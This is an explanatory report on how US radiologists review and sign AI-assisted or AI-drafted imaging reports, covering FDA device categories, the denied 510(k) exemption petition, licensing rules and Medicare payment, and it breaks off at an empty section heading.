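# Radiologist sign-off on AI-read images as a model of human accountability

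## How a scan becomes a signed report

Radiologists are physicians who interpret images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasounds, and computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. For each imaging examination, called a study, a radiologist writes a report, signs it and places it in the patient's record, where other doctors use it to decide on treatment.

Software now does part of the work of interpreting scans. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to an overview in Knowable Magazine. Some programs mark suspicious spots on an image, some move urgent cases up the queue, and a newer kind drafts the report. In most settings a physician still signs that report and takes responsibility for it. The same arrangement could in principle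 work elsewhere, such as in scientific research, where AI would do much of the work and a named person would approve it and take responsibility. The value of that approval depends on what the signer does before signing.

### One chest X-ray

Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and the emergency physician orders a chest X-ray. US hospitals don't take the X-ray without that order. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program, and sets the conditions hospitals must meet to take part in it. Under its instructions for hospital inspectors, *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), only an authorized practitioner may order imaging. A good order also includes the symptoms and a specific question, according to the *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication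 of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025 by the American College of Radiology, the professional body of US radiologists. Here the question might be "collapsed lung?" The College offers such documents as education and warns against using them as a legal standard, so they show what the profession thinks good practice is.

A technologist positions the patient and takes a chest X-ray. The study then joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. Urgent studies go first, but the person who ordered the study usually decides whether it is urgent before seeing the image.

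The radiologist opens the X-ray and compares it with the patient's earlier ones. A nodule, a small round spot in the lung, is probably harmless if it looked the same five years ago, but a new one may be cancer. Suppose this man's X-ray shows two things. The first is a thin rim of air between the right lung and the chest wall. This is a pneumothorax, a partly collapsed lung, and it answers the emergency physician's question. The second is a nodule in the left lung that nobody was looking for and that was absent from an X-ray three years earlier.

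The "findings" section of the report describes in anatomical terms what is visible. The "impression" gives the conclusion, which is a specific diagnosis if possible or a list of candidates if not, along with any further tests the radiologist suggests. For a patient with a small right pneumothorax and a new left nodule, the impression might list both and recommend a follow-up CT scan. Radiologists have long dictated this text into transcription software. They then proofread it and sign it, now mostly electronically.

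The treating doctor still has to learn of the result. The American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax as an example of a finding too urgent for the usual channels, so the radiologist telephones the emergency department and records the time and the name of the person who took the call. The nodule can wait a few days, but the College also singles out significant, unexpected findings like this one, because the disease may get worse if nobody acts. Even when no AI is involved, the radiologist shares responsibility for an X-ray with the doctor who ordered it, whom the College expects to obtain the results and act on them.

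### What a signature asserts

Emergency departments often cannot wait for the final report, so a radiologist or a resident (a physician in training) may issue a preliminary one. It can be written or spoken and may well be incomplete. The American College of Radiology wants departments to label the preliminary report as such and keep it, because somebody may have treated the patient based on it. The final report is the definitive record. If a resident saw no pneumothorax at three in the morning and the senior radiologist finds one at eight, the senior radiologist must make sure the treating doctor learns of the change, and should document that in the final report.

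US hospital regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition of participation*, requires the radiologist or other practitioner who interprets a scan to "sign reports of his or her interpretations". The words "his or her" mean that the signer claims the interpretation as their own. CMS tells its inspectors to look for the signature of the practitioner who "reads and evaluates the findings of the study". That person need not always be a radiologist, because each hospital's medical staff decides which tests require one.

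Teaching hospitals have dealt for decades with reports drafted by someone other than the signer, because residents write many of them. According to *Teaching Physician Attestations*, UTHealth Houston's guidance for its own doctors, Medicare assumes that a senior physician whose signature stands alone did the interpretation personally. If a resident prepared and signed the report, the senior physician must state that they have reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and must either agree with the interpretation or edit it. CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011) instructs Medicare's payment contractors to refuse the fee if the senior physician only countersigns. The Canadian Association of Radiologists, in *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), asks that a report clearly indicate when the signer is not the person who dictated it.

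A physician who signs another's draft is claiming to have looked at the images and compared the draft with them. The electronic signature proves neither, because it records only who approved the text and when, and it would look the same if the physician had approved the text without reading it.

### Where the AI tools enter

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written by the American College of Radiology and a society for imaging informatics, sorts AI tools into several kinds by what they do with the image. US device law also treats these kinds as separate categories. All of them could be used in the case of the man with chest pain.

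Computer-aided triage (CADt) runs first, while the study is still in the queue. If the program detects signs of a pneumothorax, it moves the X-ray toward the top. This corrects a weakness of queues sorted by people who haven't seen the images. Radiologists still have just as many studies to read, however, and a pneumothorax that the program misses may wait longer than before because other cases move ahead of it. A triage flag is not a diagnosis, and the American College of Radiology advises against using triage software as a diagnostic tool unless a practice has made an informed decision to go beyond the software's intended use.

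When the radiologist has the image open, computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a region, for example with a box around a nodule. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterizes what is in the box, for example by scoring how likely the nodule is to be cancer. Many products combine the two, and others measure things, such as a nodule's diameter or an organ's volume. Draft-report AI goes furthest, using the whole image to write preliminary text for the findings and impression.

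In every case, the College expects the user to be a "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the AI and can judge whether its output is valid. It recommends against storing AI output permanently unless such a person has worked it into the normal report. A physician is therefore supposed to judge an AI suggestion before it enters the record. AI results can't inform that judgment if they arrive too late. In a large clinical rollout that Antonopoulos described for the Radiological Society of North America, only one in five was available before reporting.

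The best recent figures on AI use come from the United Kingdom, where the heads of all radiology departments answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. In the census, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier according to the college's summary, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The most common use was help with interpreting images, at 58% of departments, followed by image acquisition (41%), prioritization (26%) and report drafting (11%). The census groups drafting with administrative tasks such as staff rotas, so the 11% may include tools that only tidy up dictated text.

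These figures are shares of departments, so a department with one program on one scanner counts the same as one that uses AI all day. Data on individual radiologists are less complete. *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, an article on the trade news site AuntMinnie, covered a survey of 215 breast radiologists in which 47% had adopted AI for cancer detection, 11.2% planned to and 41.8% had not. Breast imaging adopted AI early, so the share of all radiologists who use AI for detection could well be lower.

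### From author to reviewer

Draft-report AI writes a first version of the report, a task that triage, detection and diagnosis tools leave to the radiologist. Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the FDA had granted breakthrough designation to chest X-ray drafting tools from Cognita and Aidoc. The designation brings closer contact with the agency and sometimes faster review. Aidoc's covers four life-threatening findings. As of late June 2026, the agency had not authorized any draft-report tools for sale, but radiology practices were already using them in research studies with ethics-board approval. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that the radiologist's job shifts from dictating to "just QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements".

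Reviewing a drafted report changes the order of the radiologist's work. A radiologist writing a report starts from the image and puts what they see into words, whereas a reviewer already has the sentences. Checking a sentence is fairly easy. If the draft mentions a small right pneumothorax, the radiologist looks at the edge of the right lung. An omission is much harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a nodule in the left lung, no sentence directs the radiologist there, and they will find it only by searching the whole image as though there were no draft. That search is a large part of the work the draft was meant to save.

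How often the reviewer needs to intervene depends on the model. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten models, told Palmer that they tend to measure and locate findings poorly and still invent some, though they differ widely. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, said accuracy must be "very, very high", since a radiologist who distrusts the draft gains nothing from it. However, radiologists who trust an accurate draft have less reason to search the scan themselves.

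The teaching-hospital rule, under which a senior physician reviews the image and the resident's draft and then agrees with the draft or edits it, is an imperfect model for signing off on AI drafts. A senior physician can ask a resident what made her suspicious, but the neural networks behind these tools typically provide no explanation of how they reached a result, as Knowable Magazine points out. The profession has also been much stricter about nonphysicians who draft reports than about AI. A 2021 resolution of the American College of Radiology holds that nonphysicians should not interpret images even under supervision, and a draft can count as an interpretation even if only the radiologist will see it. An assistant who drafted a report on a patient's X-ray for the radiologist to edit would therefore break that rule. For generative AI that does the same, the College's AI practice parameter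 recommends additional oversight.

In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) rejects as too narrow a future in which radiologists mainly oversee algorithms, correct the occasional error and sign. More practically, Wu argues that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who trained by writing thousands of reports has that understanding, but it is less clear how someone who has only ever edited drafts would acquire it.

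### Measuring a reader

The same few terms describe how well a reader performs, whether the reader is a person, a program or a pair. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases the reader calls negative. In screening, which examines people without symptoms, a positive call leads to recall, meaning the clinic asks the person back for further tests. Double reading means that two readers assess the same study, as is usual in European breast screening.

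The invented numbers below are for 1,000 people who attend screening, 20 of whom have the disease.

| Who decides | Diseased people recalled (of 20) | Healthy people recalled (of 980) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 16 | 49 | 80% | 95% | 6.5% |
| Two readers, either of whom can recall | 18 | 98 | 90% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Two readers who settle disagreements together | 17 | 49 | 85% | 95% | 6.6% |

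The single reader correctly clears about 95% of the healthy people, but only about one in four of those recalled (16 of 65) has the disease, because healthy people are far more numerous. A second reader who can recall people independently finds two more cases but also raises 49 more false alarms. Discussion between the readers removes those extra false alarms but, in this example, also loses one of the two extra cases.

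Specificity matters more when a program drafts reports, because a draft can contain any of thousands of abnormalities, while a detection tool may look for only one. Suppose a program checks each X-ray for 100 conditions, with a specificity of 99% for each. On a healthy chest it will report one false finding on average, and the reviewer has to remove every false finding. If the program's errors are independent, about 63% of healthy chests will get at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

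A program's score when tested alone is also a poor guide to the quality of the signed report. Most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%. The radiologists would still find some of the 5% that the tool missed, so the pair could outperform either alone. For that to happen, the radiologist has to accept the tool's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones without knowing in advance which are which.

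### Four jobs for one signature

The signature at the bottom of the man's report marks a check of the work. The University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023), a hospital policy, forbids the release of any radiology report before a radiologist has signed it. Its stated purpose is to verify that reports are accurate. The signature also meets a legal requirement, which an inspector can confirm from the record without knowing how to read a chest image.

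The signature also shows whose interpretation Medicare is paying for. Under eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, the current federal rule, the program pays a physician for interpreting an image only if there is a written report for the patient's record. Finally, the signature identifies who is responsible for errors. The American College of Radiology says that when AI is used, practices and their physicians "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care those physicians give.

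These jobs usually go together, but one being done doesn't show that the others were. A radiologist who signs an AI draft after a glance has satisfied the inspector and put a name on the record without checking the work. A second program might one day check drafts better than a tired human does, but it has no license to lose and a patient cannot sue it. The case for keeping a human signature as a check depends on how often signers catch errors in the drafts. If only regulation and payment hold the signature in place, a change of rules could remove it without making any patient less safe.

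## How device and practice rules assign the decision to a physician

In the US, the physician's role in checking what an AI program found comes from two bodies of law rather than a single rule. Device law controls what a company may sell and what it may claim its software does, while practice rules control who may interpret a scan and whose name goes on the report. A company could therefore win permission to sell a program that reads X-rays on its own, and its hospital customers might still need a physician to sign the report.

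### Four categories of assisting software

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the agency. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are testing and labeling requirements specific to the type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

The four main categories of radiology AI are all class II devices. Their definitions in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the online federal regulations (eCFR) limit what the software may do and reserve the decision for a clinician.

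| Category | What the software may do | Wording that reserves the decision | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADx (21 CFR 892.2060) | Characterize a lesion as suspicious for cancer | "Diagnostic and patient management decisions are made by the clinical user" | Clinicians read better with it; how the software performs alone |
| CADe (892.2070) | Mark parts of an image that may be abnormal | "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" | Clinicians read better with it; how the software performs alone |
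| CADt (892.2080) | Notify clinicians that an urgent study is waiting | "does not remove cases from a reading queue" | Triage works, for example by speeding up review; how the software performs alone |
| CADe/x (892.2090) | Find, locate and characterize fractures, lesions and other findings | "not intended as a replacement for a complete clinician's review" | Clinicians detect or diagnose better with it; how the software performs alone |

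In the case of the man with chest pain, triage software could alert the radiologist to his X-ray but could not mark where the air was. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software says these programs provide nothing from the image analysis beyond the alert. This limit is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist who gets an alert from a pneumothorax program knows which condition it flagged. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), which created the category, listed the risk that clinicians would use alerts to interpret images and addressed it through testing and labeling.

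A CADe program could mark the man's nodule, but its maker could not sell it for triage or for recommending a diagnosis.

For every category except triage, the maker has to show that clinicians read images better with the software than without it. The usual evidence is a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without the software and researchers compare both sets of answers with the known diagnoses. The CADe/x rule also requires the readers to match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience.

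A reader study tests the physician and the software as a pair, but an average improvement can hide harm. Suppose that in a hypothetical study, radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers unaided. With the software, they find 12 more but miss 4 that they would otherwise have caught, because the software did not mark them. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%, although four patients are worse off. None of the four rules requires the maker to report such patients separately.

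The wording about clinical decisions doesn't bind the radiologist either, because it only defines the product. If a radiologist accepts every CADx score without looking at the lesion, the maker has still sold a legal device. The FDA regulates devices and mostly leaves the practice of medicine to the states.

### Why it pays to claim only assistance

A new type of device starts in class III, however low its risk, if nothing like it was on sale before May 28, 1976. Its maker can ask the FDA for a De Novo classification, which creates a new category in class I or II if the agency is satisfied that it knows enough about the risks to write controls for them.

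Later companies can use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Broadly, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

Triage software shows how the two routes work together. In September 2017, Viz.ai requested a De Novo classification for ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to possible strokes, and the FDA granted it in February 2018. From then on, according to the agency's order, other makers of equivalent triage software could use ContaCT as a predicate and skip the De Novo request. The main CADe devices, including those for mammograms and for lung nodules on X-rays, reached this point later, when the FDA moved them from class III to class II in early 2020.

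Most AI devices now take the 510(k) route. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 84 authorizations by 510(k) and two by De Novo across all medical specialties in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026). The De Novos were for neurological classification and burn wounds.

A company that sells its software as an assistant can match the intended use of hundreds of earlier products. The existing definitions exclude programs that clear normal chest X-rays with no radiologist, so a company selling one would need a De Novo classification, as the maker of the diabetic eye screening program IDx-DR did, or full premarket approval. It would also need stronger evidence, because an assistant can miss some cases and still improve the radiologist's performance, but no radiologist would catch the cases that a program working alone misses.

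Companies therefore have a reason to call their software an assistant, regardless of what it could do alone. The FDA categorizes software more by its claimed use than by its technology. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (September 2026) reported the clearance of a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA cleared it as CADe, which means it detects and locates suspected abnormalities for a clinician to judge. Companies also use foundation models to draft whole reports, so a label that includes a radiologist is weak evidence that the software needs one.

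### The petition to skip premarket review

On October 22, 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let established makers skip the 510(k) for all four categories. The agency published the terms of the request in the Federal Register (2025). A company with one clearance for triage software could sell further triage products without a new review. One clearance for a CADe, CADx or CADe/x product would let a company do the same in all three of those categories. In return, the company would monitor its products after sale and train their users. Makers would still have to test their software under the special controls, but the FDA would no longer check the results before a product went on sale.

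When the FDA decides whether to exempt a type of device, it considers, among other things, whether users would notice a harmful change in the device, by looking or by routine testing, before anyone was hurt. The petition argued that radiologists would, because they examine the same images as the software. Much of the case for sign-off depends on the same assumption.

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed nor flatly opposed the petition. Its *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) relayed members' worries and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the exemption. Members feared that the work of ensuring software was safe would shift from makers and the regulator to hospitals and radiologists. Large institutions might manage, but small practices often can't test software themselves. The College also worried that a company might get a simple product cleared just to unlock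 the exemption for a more complex one, so it wanted earlier clearances to count only for similar technology, types of scan and parts of the body.

The College's comment also describes a weakness in how the FDA learns about errors. The agency's public database of device problems relies on people filing reports, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI suggestion rarely stops work to file one. Radiologists usually just write their own conclusion in the patient's report, so the patient gets the right answer but the FDA never learns that the software was wrong. The College therefore wanted makers to sell exempt devices only to sites that contribute performance data to an independent national registry.

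The College also argued that if only people qualified to read images unaided could use these devices, studies of whether readers improve might matter less, and the FDA could consider relying on tests of the software alone. Those tests are cheaper and easier to run for many findings at once. But this change would have weakened the evidence about sign-off. A radiologist who is qualified to reject a wrong suggestion may still accept it, and reader studies are the main evidence, before a product goes on sale, of what radiologists do with its suggestions.

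The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption outright. It pointed out that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying an urgent case, whereas a conventional device might visibly break. It also argued that a company's success with mammograms is little evidence that its lung nodule software will work, because the images, patients and diseases differ. It considered monitoring after sale too underdeveloped to replace review before sale. The society did agree with Harrison.ai that the present system is too rigid, because makers often have to keep a cleared model "locked" even when an update would keep it accurate as patients and scanners change.

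The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before a legal deadline after which the petition would have succeeded by default. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reported that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. The agency gave several reasons:

- One clearance doesn't show that a company is good at developing the next device, or that it will use the same methods.
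- Testing whether software finds a lesion requires different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion that the user has found.
- The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan for monitoring its products after sale.
- Radiologists can't be counted on to notice the software's errors in time.

On the last point, the agency argued that nobody may know a patient's true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. Its example was a screening mammogram. If the software marks a suspicious spot, the physician often can't be certain the mark is right without a biopsy.

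The four categories leave the decision to a clinician, but the FDA doubts that clinicians can reliably detect the software's errors case by case, which is a serious objection to treating sign-off as a sufficient safeguard. The two positions are compatible if testing before sale shows that radiologists do better on average with the software, and the radiologist then applies judgment to each patient. On that view, a signature adds to the testing but can't replace it. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also gave a narrower reason for refusing the exemption, arguing that it had no legal power to grant it.

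As an alternative, the FDA recommended predetermined change control plans, which let a maker describe future updates in its clearance application and then make them without a new application. In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it didn't address the main problem, which is that the FDA's evidence requirements don't suit software that looks for many findings at once.

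The FDA and Harrison.ai draw different conclusions from the same statistic. Over several years, the FDA put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of device, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of those applicants already had a similar device on the market. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence, while Harrison.ai argues that a requirement every applicant initially fails is probably misplaced. The statistic alone can't settle the dispute. It would help to know how often the holds led companies to change their software rather than just submit more paperwork.

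### Software that drafts the report

The mismatch that Harrison.ai complains about is greatest for draft-report AI. Three companies received breakthrough designations for it in 2026: Cognita in March, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. A designation doesn't permit a company to sell its product. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai says only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization, though that figure includes recently designated devices that have had little time to get it.

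A designation can also cover only a small part of what a product does. Aidoc expects First Read, its drafting tool, to report on more than 100 findings (Healthcare Dive, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). The designation covers only four of them, as Aidoc acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement (2026).

All three companies keep a radiologist in the process. Aidoc told Healthcare Dive that a radiologist must sign every First Read report. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent company, says that licensed radiologists review and finalize the text. With Harrison.ai's software, a radiologist reviews, edits and approves each draft. The companies expect physicians to use the software this way, but this description also best fits the existing device categories.

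Fitting the testing into those categories is much harder. Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every possible finding separately would be "infeasible". A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a drafting tool covers 100 findings and a reader study needs 50 positive X-rays for each. If no X-ray counts toward more than one finding, the study needs 5,000 X-rays. If 16 radiologists read each one with and without the software, they do 160,000 readings. X-rays with several findings would reduce the total, but the researchers would also need healthy chests and would have to check whether each draft got the location, severity and change over time right. As of June 2026, the FDA had not set out how it would regulate generative AI, according to Healthcare Dive.

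A narrower drafting tool has already reached the market through an existing category, CADe/x software. On July 28, 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared the See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (K260303), which DeepHealth sells for breast ultrasound. Healthcare Dive reported that the tool locates suspicious lesions, describes their shape, orientation and margins, and generates a report with findings and an impression. The radiologist controls the final assessment. In a study with 16 radiologists, the company found that the tool improved sensitivity for breast cancer by 8%.

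Breast ultrasound is a favorable case for this approach. The tool examines one organ, and its draft uses BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for breast findings, according to RT Medical. A radiologist can compare each description with the lesion on the screen. A chest X-ray draft covers far more anatomy and many unrelated diseases, so the breast tool's clearance doesn't show that the same category would suit that kind of draft.

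The category's wording would also limit how much time a chest X-ray draft could save, because CADe/x software may not replace a clinician's complete review. If the FDA applied that condition to chest X-ray drafts, radiologists would still have to search the whole image and could save time only on dictating and typing. A company that promised larger savings would be implying that radiologists could skip part of the review.

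Some software that helps write reports needs no FDA review. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a device, if clinicians can independently review the basis for the programs' recommendations. Programs that analyze medical images are still devices. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on the rest. According to a news passage quoted on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, products that give a single recommendation can now avoid FDA review if they meet the other criteria. The change also appears to let generative AI summarize a radiologist's findings without FDA review.

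Whether a program counts as a device therefore depends on what goes into it. Software that looks at the man's X-ray and writes "small right pneumothorax" is a device. Software that turns the radiologist's dictated findings into an impression may not be, even though it could leave the nodule out of the impression, where the treating doctor is most likely to look for it. If it is not a device, the FDA would not have reviewed it, and the radiologist's proofreading would be the main safeguard.

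### Who may interpret and sign

A physician would still be required even if the FDA authorized software to read scans alone, because other rules govern the interpretation. The most general are state medical licensing laws. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, for example, makes it an offense to diagnose a disease without a license. A radiologist who reads scans from another state generally needs a license in the state where the patient is.

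Software can't hold a medical license. This isn't a problem when a licensed radiologist adopts the AI suggestion as their own interpretation, but it is less clear what licensing law would require if the software issued the result. Automated analyzers already produce blood counts that go to the treating doctor without a physician interpreting each one, and this isn't considered practicing medicine. An autonomous X-ray result might count as a test result of this kind or as a diagnosis, and legislatures and medical boards wrote most of their rules before they had to decide which.

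A Medicare rule, 42 CFR 482.26, requires whoever interprets a scan to sign the report. The rule doesn't mention AI, and it applies only to hospitals that take part in Medicare, not to independent imaging centers. It also assumes that a practitioner has interpreted the scan, so a hospital that let software report some X-rays alone could argue that there was no human interpretation to sign. An inspector could reply that the hospital had failed to provide one. Medicare's payment rules give hospitals another reason not to test that argument.

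Mammography has the strictest rule. Under 21 CFR 900.12, a physician who interprets mammograms must have a state license and specific training, and must generally have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years to stay qualified. Every report must name the interpreting physician and give an overall assessment. The facility must also follow up positive results and compare them with biopsy findings, for each physician and for the facility as a whole. This comparison checks the signer's judgments against tissue evidence. The FDA said in its denial that a physician lacks this evidence when reading the image.

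The FDA administers the mammography rule as well as the device categories. If it authorized a program to clear normal mammograms without a physician, US facilities would still need a qualified physician's name on every report until the agency changed that rule too.

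## How payment depends on a physician's interpretation

If a US hospital let software interpret X-rays without a physician, nobody could bill Medicare for the interpretation. Medicare splits the price of most imaging into a technical component, which pays for the equipment, the supplies and the technologist who takes the image, and a professional component, which pays for a physician's interpretation. A business that provides both can bill for them together as a global fee equal to their sum, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026).

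### What a physician must do to be paid

The rule that makes payment conditional on a written report, 42 CFR 415.120 (eCFR), also limits payment to "identifiable, direct, and discrete" services to an individual patient. It excludes a physician's supervisory or administrative work for the hospital, which the hospital has to fund from other payments it receives.

That exclusion affects how hospitals can oversee AI. If a radiologist spends a day reading 100 X-rays with an AI program's help, Medicare pays for 100 interpretations. If she instead spends the day comparing a sample of the program's past results with the patients' later diagnoses, the physician fee schedule pays nothing. Yet the audit might prevent more errors, for example by revealing that the program misses nodules behind the heart.

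Medicare also distinguishes an interpretation from a "review". Under its claims manual, as reproduced in Molina Healthcare's *X-Rays and EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients*, Medicare does not pay separately when a physician looks at an X-ray without writing a complete report like the one a specialist would prepare. An emergency physician who glances at the man's chest X-ray and notes "small pneumothorax" has done a review. If she writes a full report, she may be able to bill for it, but Medicare normally pays for only one interpretation of each emergency X-ray. Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) explains that Medicare intends to pay for the interpretation used in treating the patient. The payment rules therefore require a physician, though not always a radiologist.

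A written report is a weaker test of whether a physician interpreted the images when a program can draft a complete one in seconds. EKG machines, which record heart tracings, raised a similar problem long before generative AI because they have printed their own interpretations for decades. An old instruction from a Medicare contractor, reposted on a forum of AAPC, an association for medical coders, required a report to do more than repeat a computerized interpretation and to demonstrate "cognitive work" by the physician. A radiologist who agrees with every word of an AI draft would have trouble demonstrating such work.

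### What a chest X-ray pays

Medicare prices each service in relative value units (RVUs). Work RVUs measure the physician's time and effort, and other RVUs cover practice expenses and malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts the RVUs for local costs, adds them up, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the factor for most physicians will fall from about $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027.

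In 2026, CMS cut work RVUs by 2.5% for most services that it doesn't pay for by time, which lowered a two-view chest X-ray (billing code 71046) from 0.22 work RVUs to about 0.21. At the 2027 rate of $32.63 per RVU, the physician's work is worth about $6.85. Practice expenses and malpractice insurance bring the professional component to roughly $10. The technical component is roughly $20 to $25 at an independent imaging center. Patients usually owe a fifth of these amounts.

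The man with chest pain is 60, five years too young for Medicare by age, so suppose he qualifies through a disability.

| Who interprets his X-ray | Professional component | Technical component |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist, at an independent imaging center | About $10, to the radiologist | About $20 to $25, to the center |
| A radiologist, at a hospital | About $10 or slightly less, to the radiologist | Medicare pays the hospital through a separate system |
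| An emergency physician who looks but writes no full report | Nothing | Medicare pays the hospital through a separate system |
| Software alone | Nothing | In principle the same as with a radiologist, because the image cost as much to produce |

Without a physician's interpretation, the professional component, about a third of the global fee, is not paid. The loss falls mainly on radiologists. Many US hospitals contract with independent radiology practices that bill for their own interpretations, so those hospitals never receive the professional component. These hospitals might even gain from software that produced results faster, if other rules allowed its use.

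The payment that depends on interpretation also varies widely between types of scan. In the 2027 proposal, a CT scan of the arm without contrast dye is worth 1.00 work RVU, and the most complex new code for MRI of blood vessels in the head and neck is worth 2.23. A radiologist would have to read about five chest X-rays to earn as much credit as for the CT scan, and about 11 to earn as much as for the MRI. Many practices use work RVUs to set radiologists' pay, so radiologists probably have the least financial reason to keep chest X-rays.

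Medicare can also recover some of the savings when physicians get faster. It plans to repeat the efficiency adjustment every three years, and it can revalue individual services. For one treatment of varicose veins, the committee that advises CMS on values recommended keeping 2.93 work RVUs even though the procedure now takes less time. CMS proposed 2.62. If AI cut the time needed to read a scan, CMS could reduce the fee in the same way and still require a physician to read it.

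### How billing codes treat AI

The American Medical Association owns CPT, the main US set of billing codes. Since 2022 it has sorted medical software into three classes by the work the software does for the physician.

- *Assistive* software detects something relevant without analyzing it or drawing a conclusion, for example by marking a possible nodule.
- *Augmentative* software analyzes or measures data in a clinically meaningful way, for example by calculating the nodule's volume.
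- *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

Assistive and augmentative software require a physician to interpret the result and write a report. Autonomous software has three levels. At the lowest, a physician must act before anything happens to the patient. At the highest, the software starts the patient's management, which continues unless a physician steps in.

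Draft-report AI doesn't fit neatly into these classes, because a program that writes "small right pneumothorax" has reached a conclusion, but a physician is involved before anyone acts on it. The professional component already pays for the report, so a practice that buys a drafting tool normally has to cover its cost from the same fee. If the tool costs $1 per chest X-ray and the fee is $10, the practice keeps $9 per X-ray, and its radiologists have to read about 11% more of them per hour to earn what they did before.

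Software that produces something new, such as a measurement that radiologists don't usually make, has a better chance of getting its own billing code. The American Medical Association issues temporary codes, which end in T, for emerging services. These codes let hospitals bill for a service and insurers track its use, but they don't guarantee payment. A temporary code usually expires after five years unless the association renews it or replaces it with a permanent one. Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan began with temporary codes and received a permanent one in 2024.

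Code 92229, introduced in 2021, covers retinal photographs that software analyzes and reports on its own. Medicare assigns the code no physician work and pays for it entirely as a practice expense. Medicare can therefore pay for an image that no physician has interpreted, but chest X-rays have no equivalent code.

### Medicare's 2027 proposals for software

Medicare's formulas work best for things with an obvious cost, such as a scanner or an hour of a technologist's time. Software may be expensive to develop but cost almost nothing for each additional use. Its price may also depend on whether the hospital buys a subscription or pays per use, and charging per use could encourage sellers to push for unnecessary analyses.

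In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim payment arrangement for hospital outpatient departments, which Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) calls a "holding pen". CMS would group 36 codes as "Software as a Medical Service", including codes for measuring brain MRI scans and mapping prostate cancer. It would move 21 of them, which it already pays for separately, into temporary payment groups at close to their 2026 rates, and set a long-term method later.

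The physician fee schedule proposal, released the same month, dealt with software mainly outside radiology. CMS proposed using the fee schedule to pay for laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*. CMS also asked primary care physicians how AI had changed the time and intensity of their work, and what they did with any time it saved. The answers could eventually affect fees, because work RVUs depend on time and intensity.

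The American College of Radiology wants Medicare's AI payment policy to "recognize physician activities". A good argument for this is that checking an AI suggestion takes effort, but the College also represents the people who would receive the money.

### The mammography add-on

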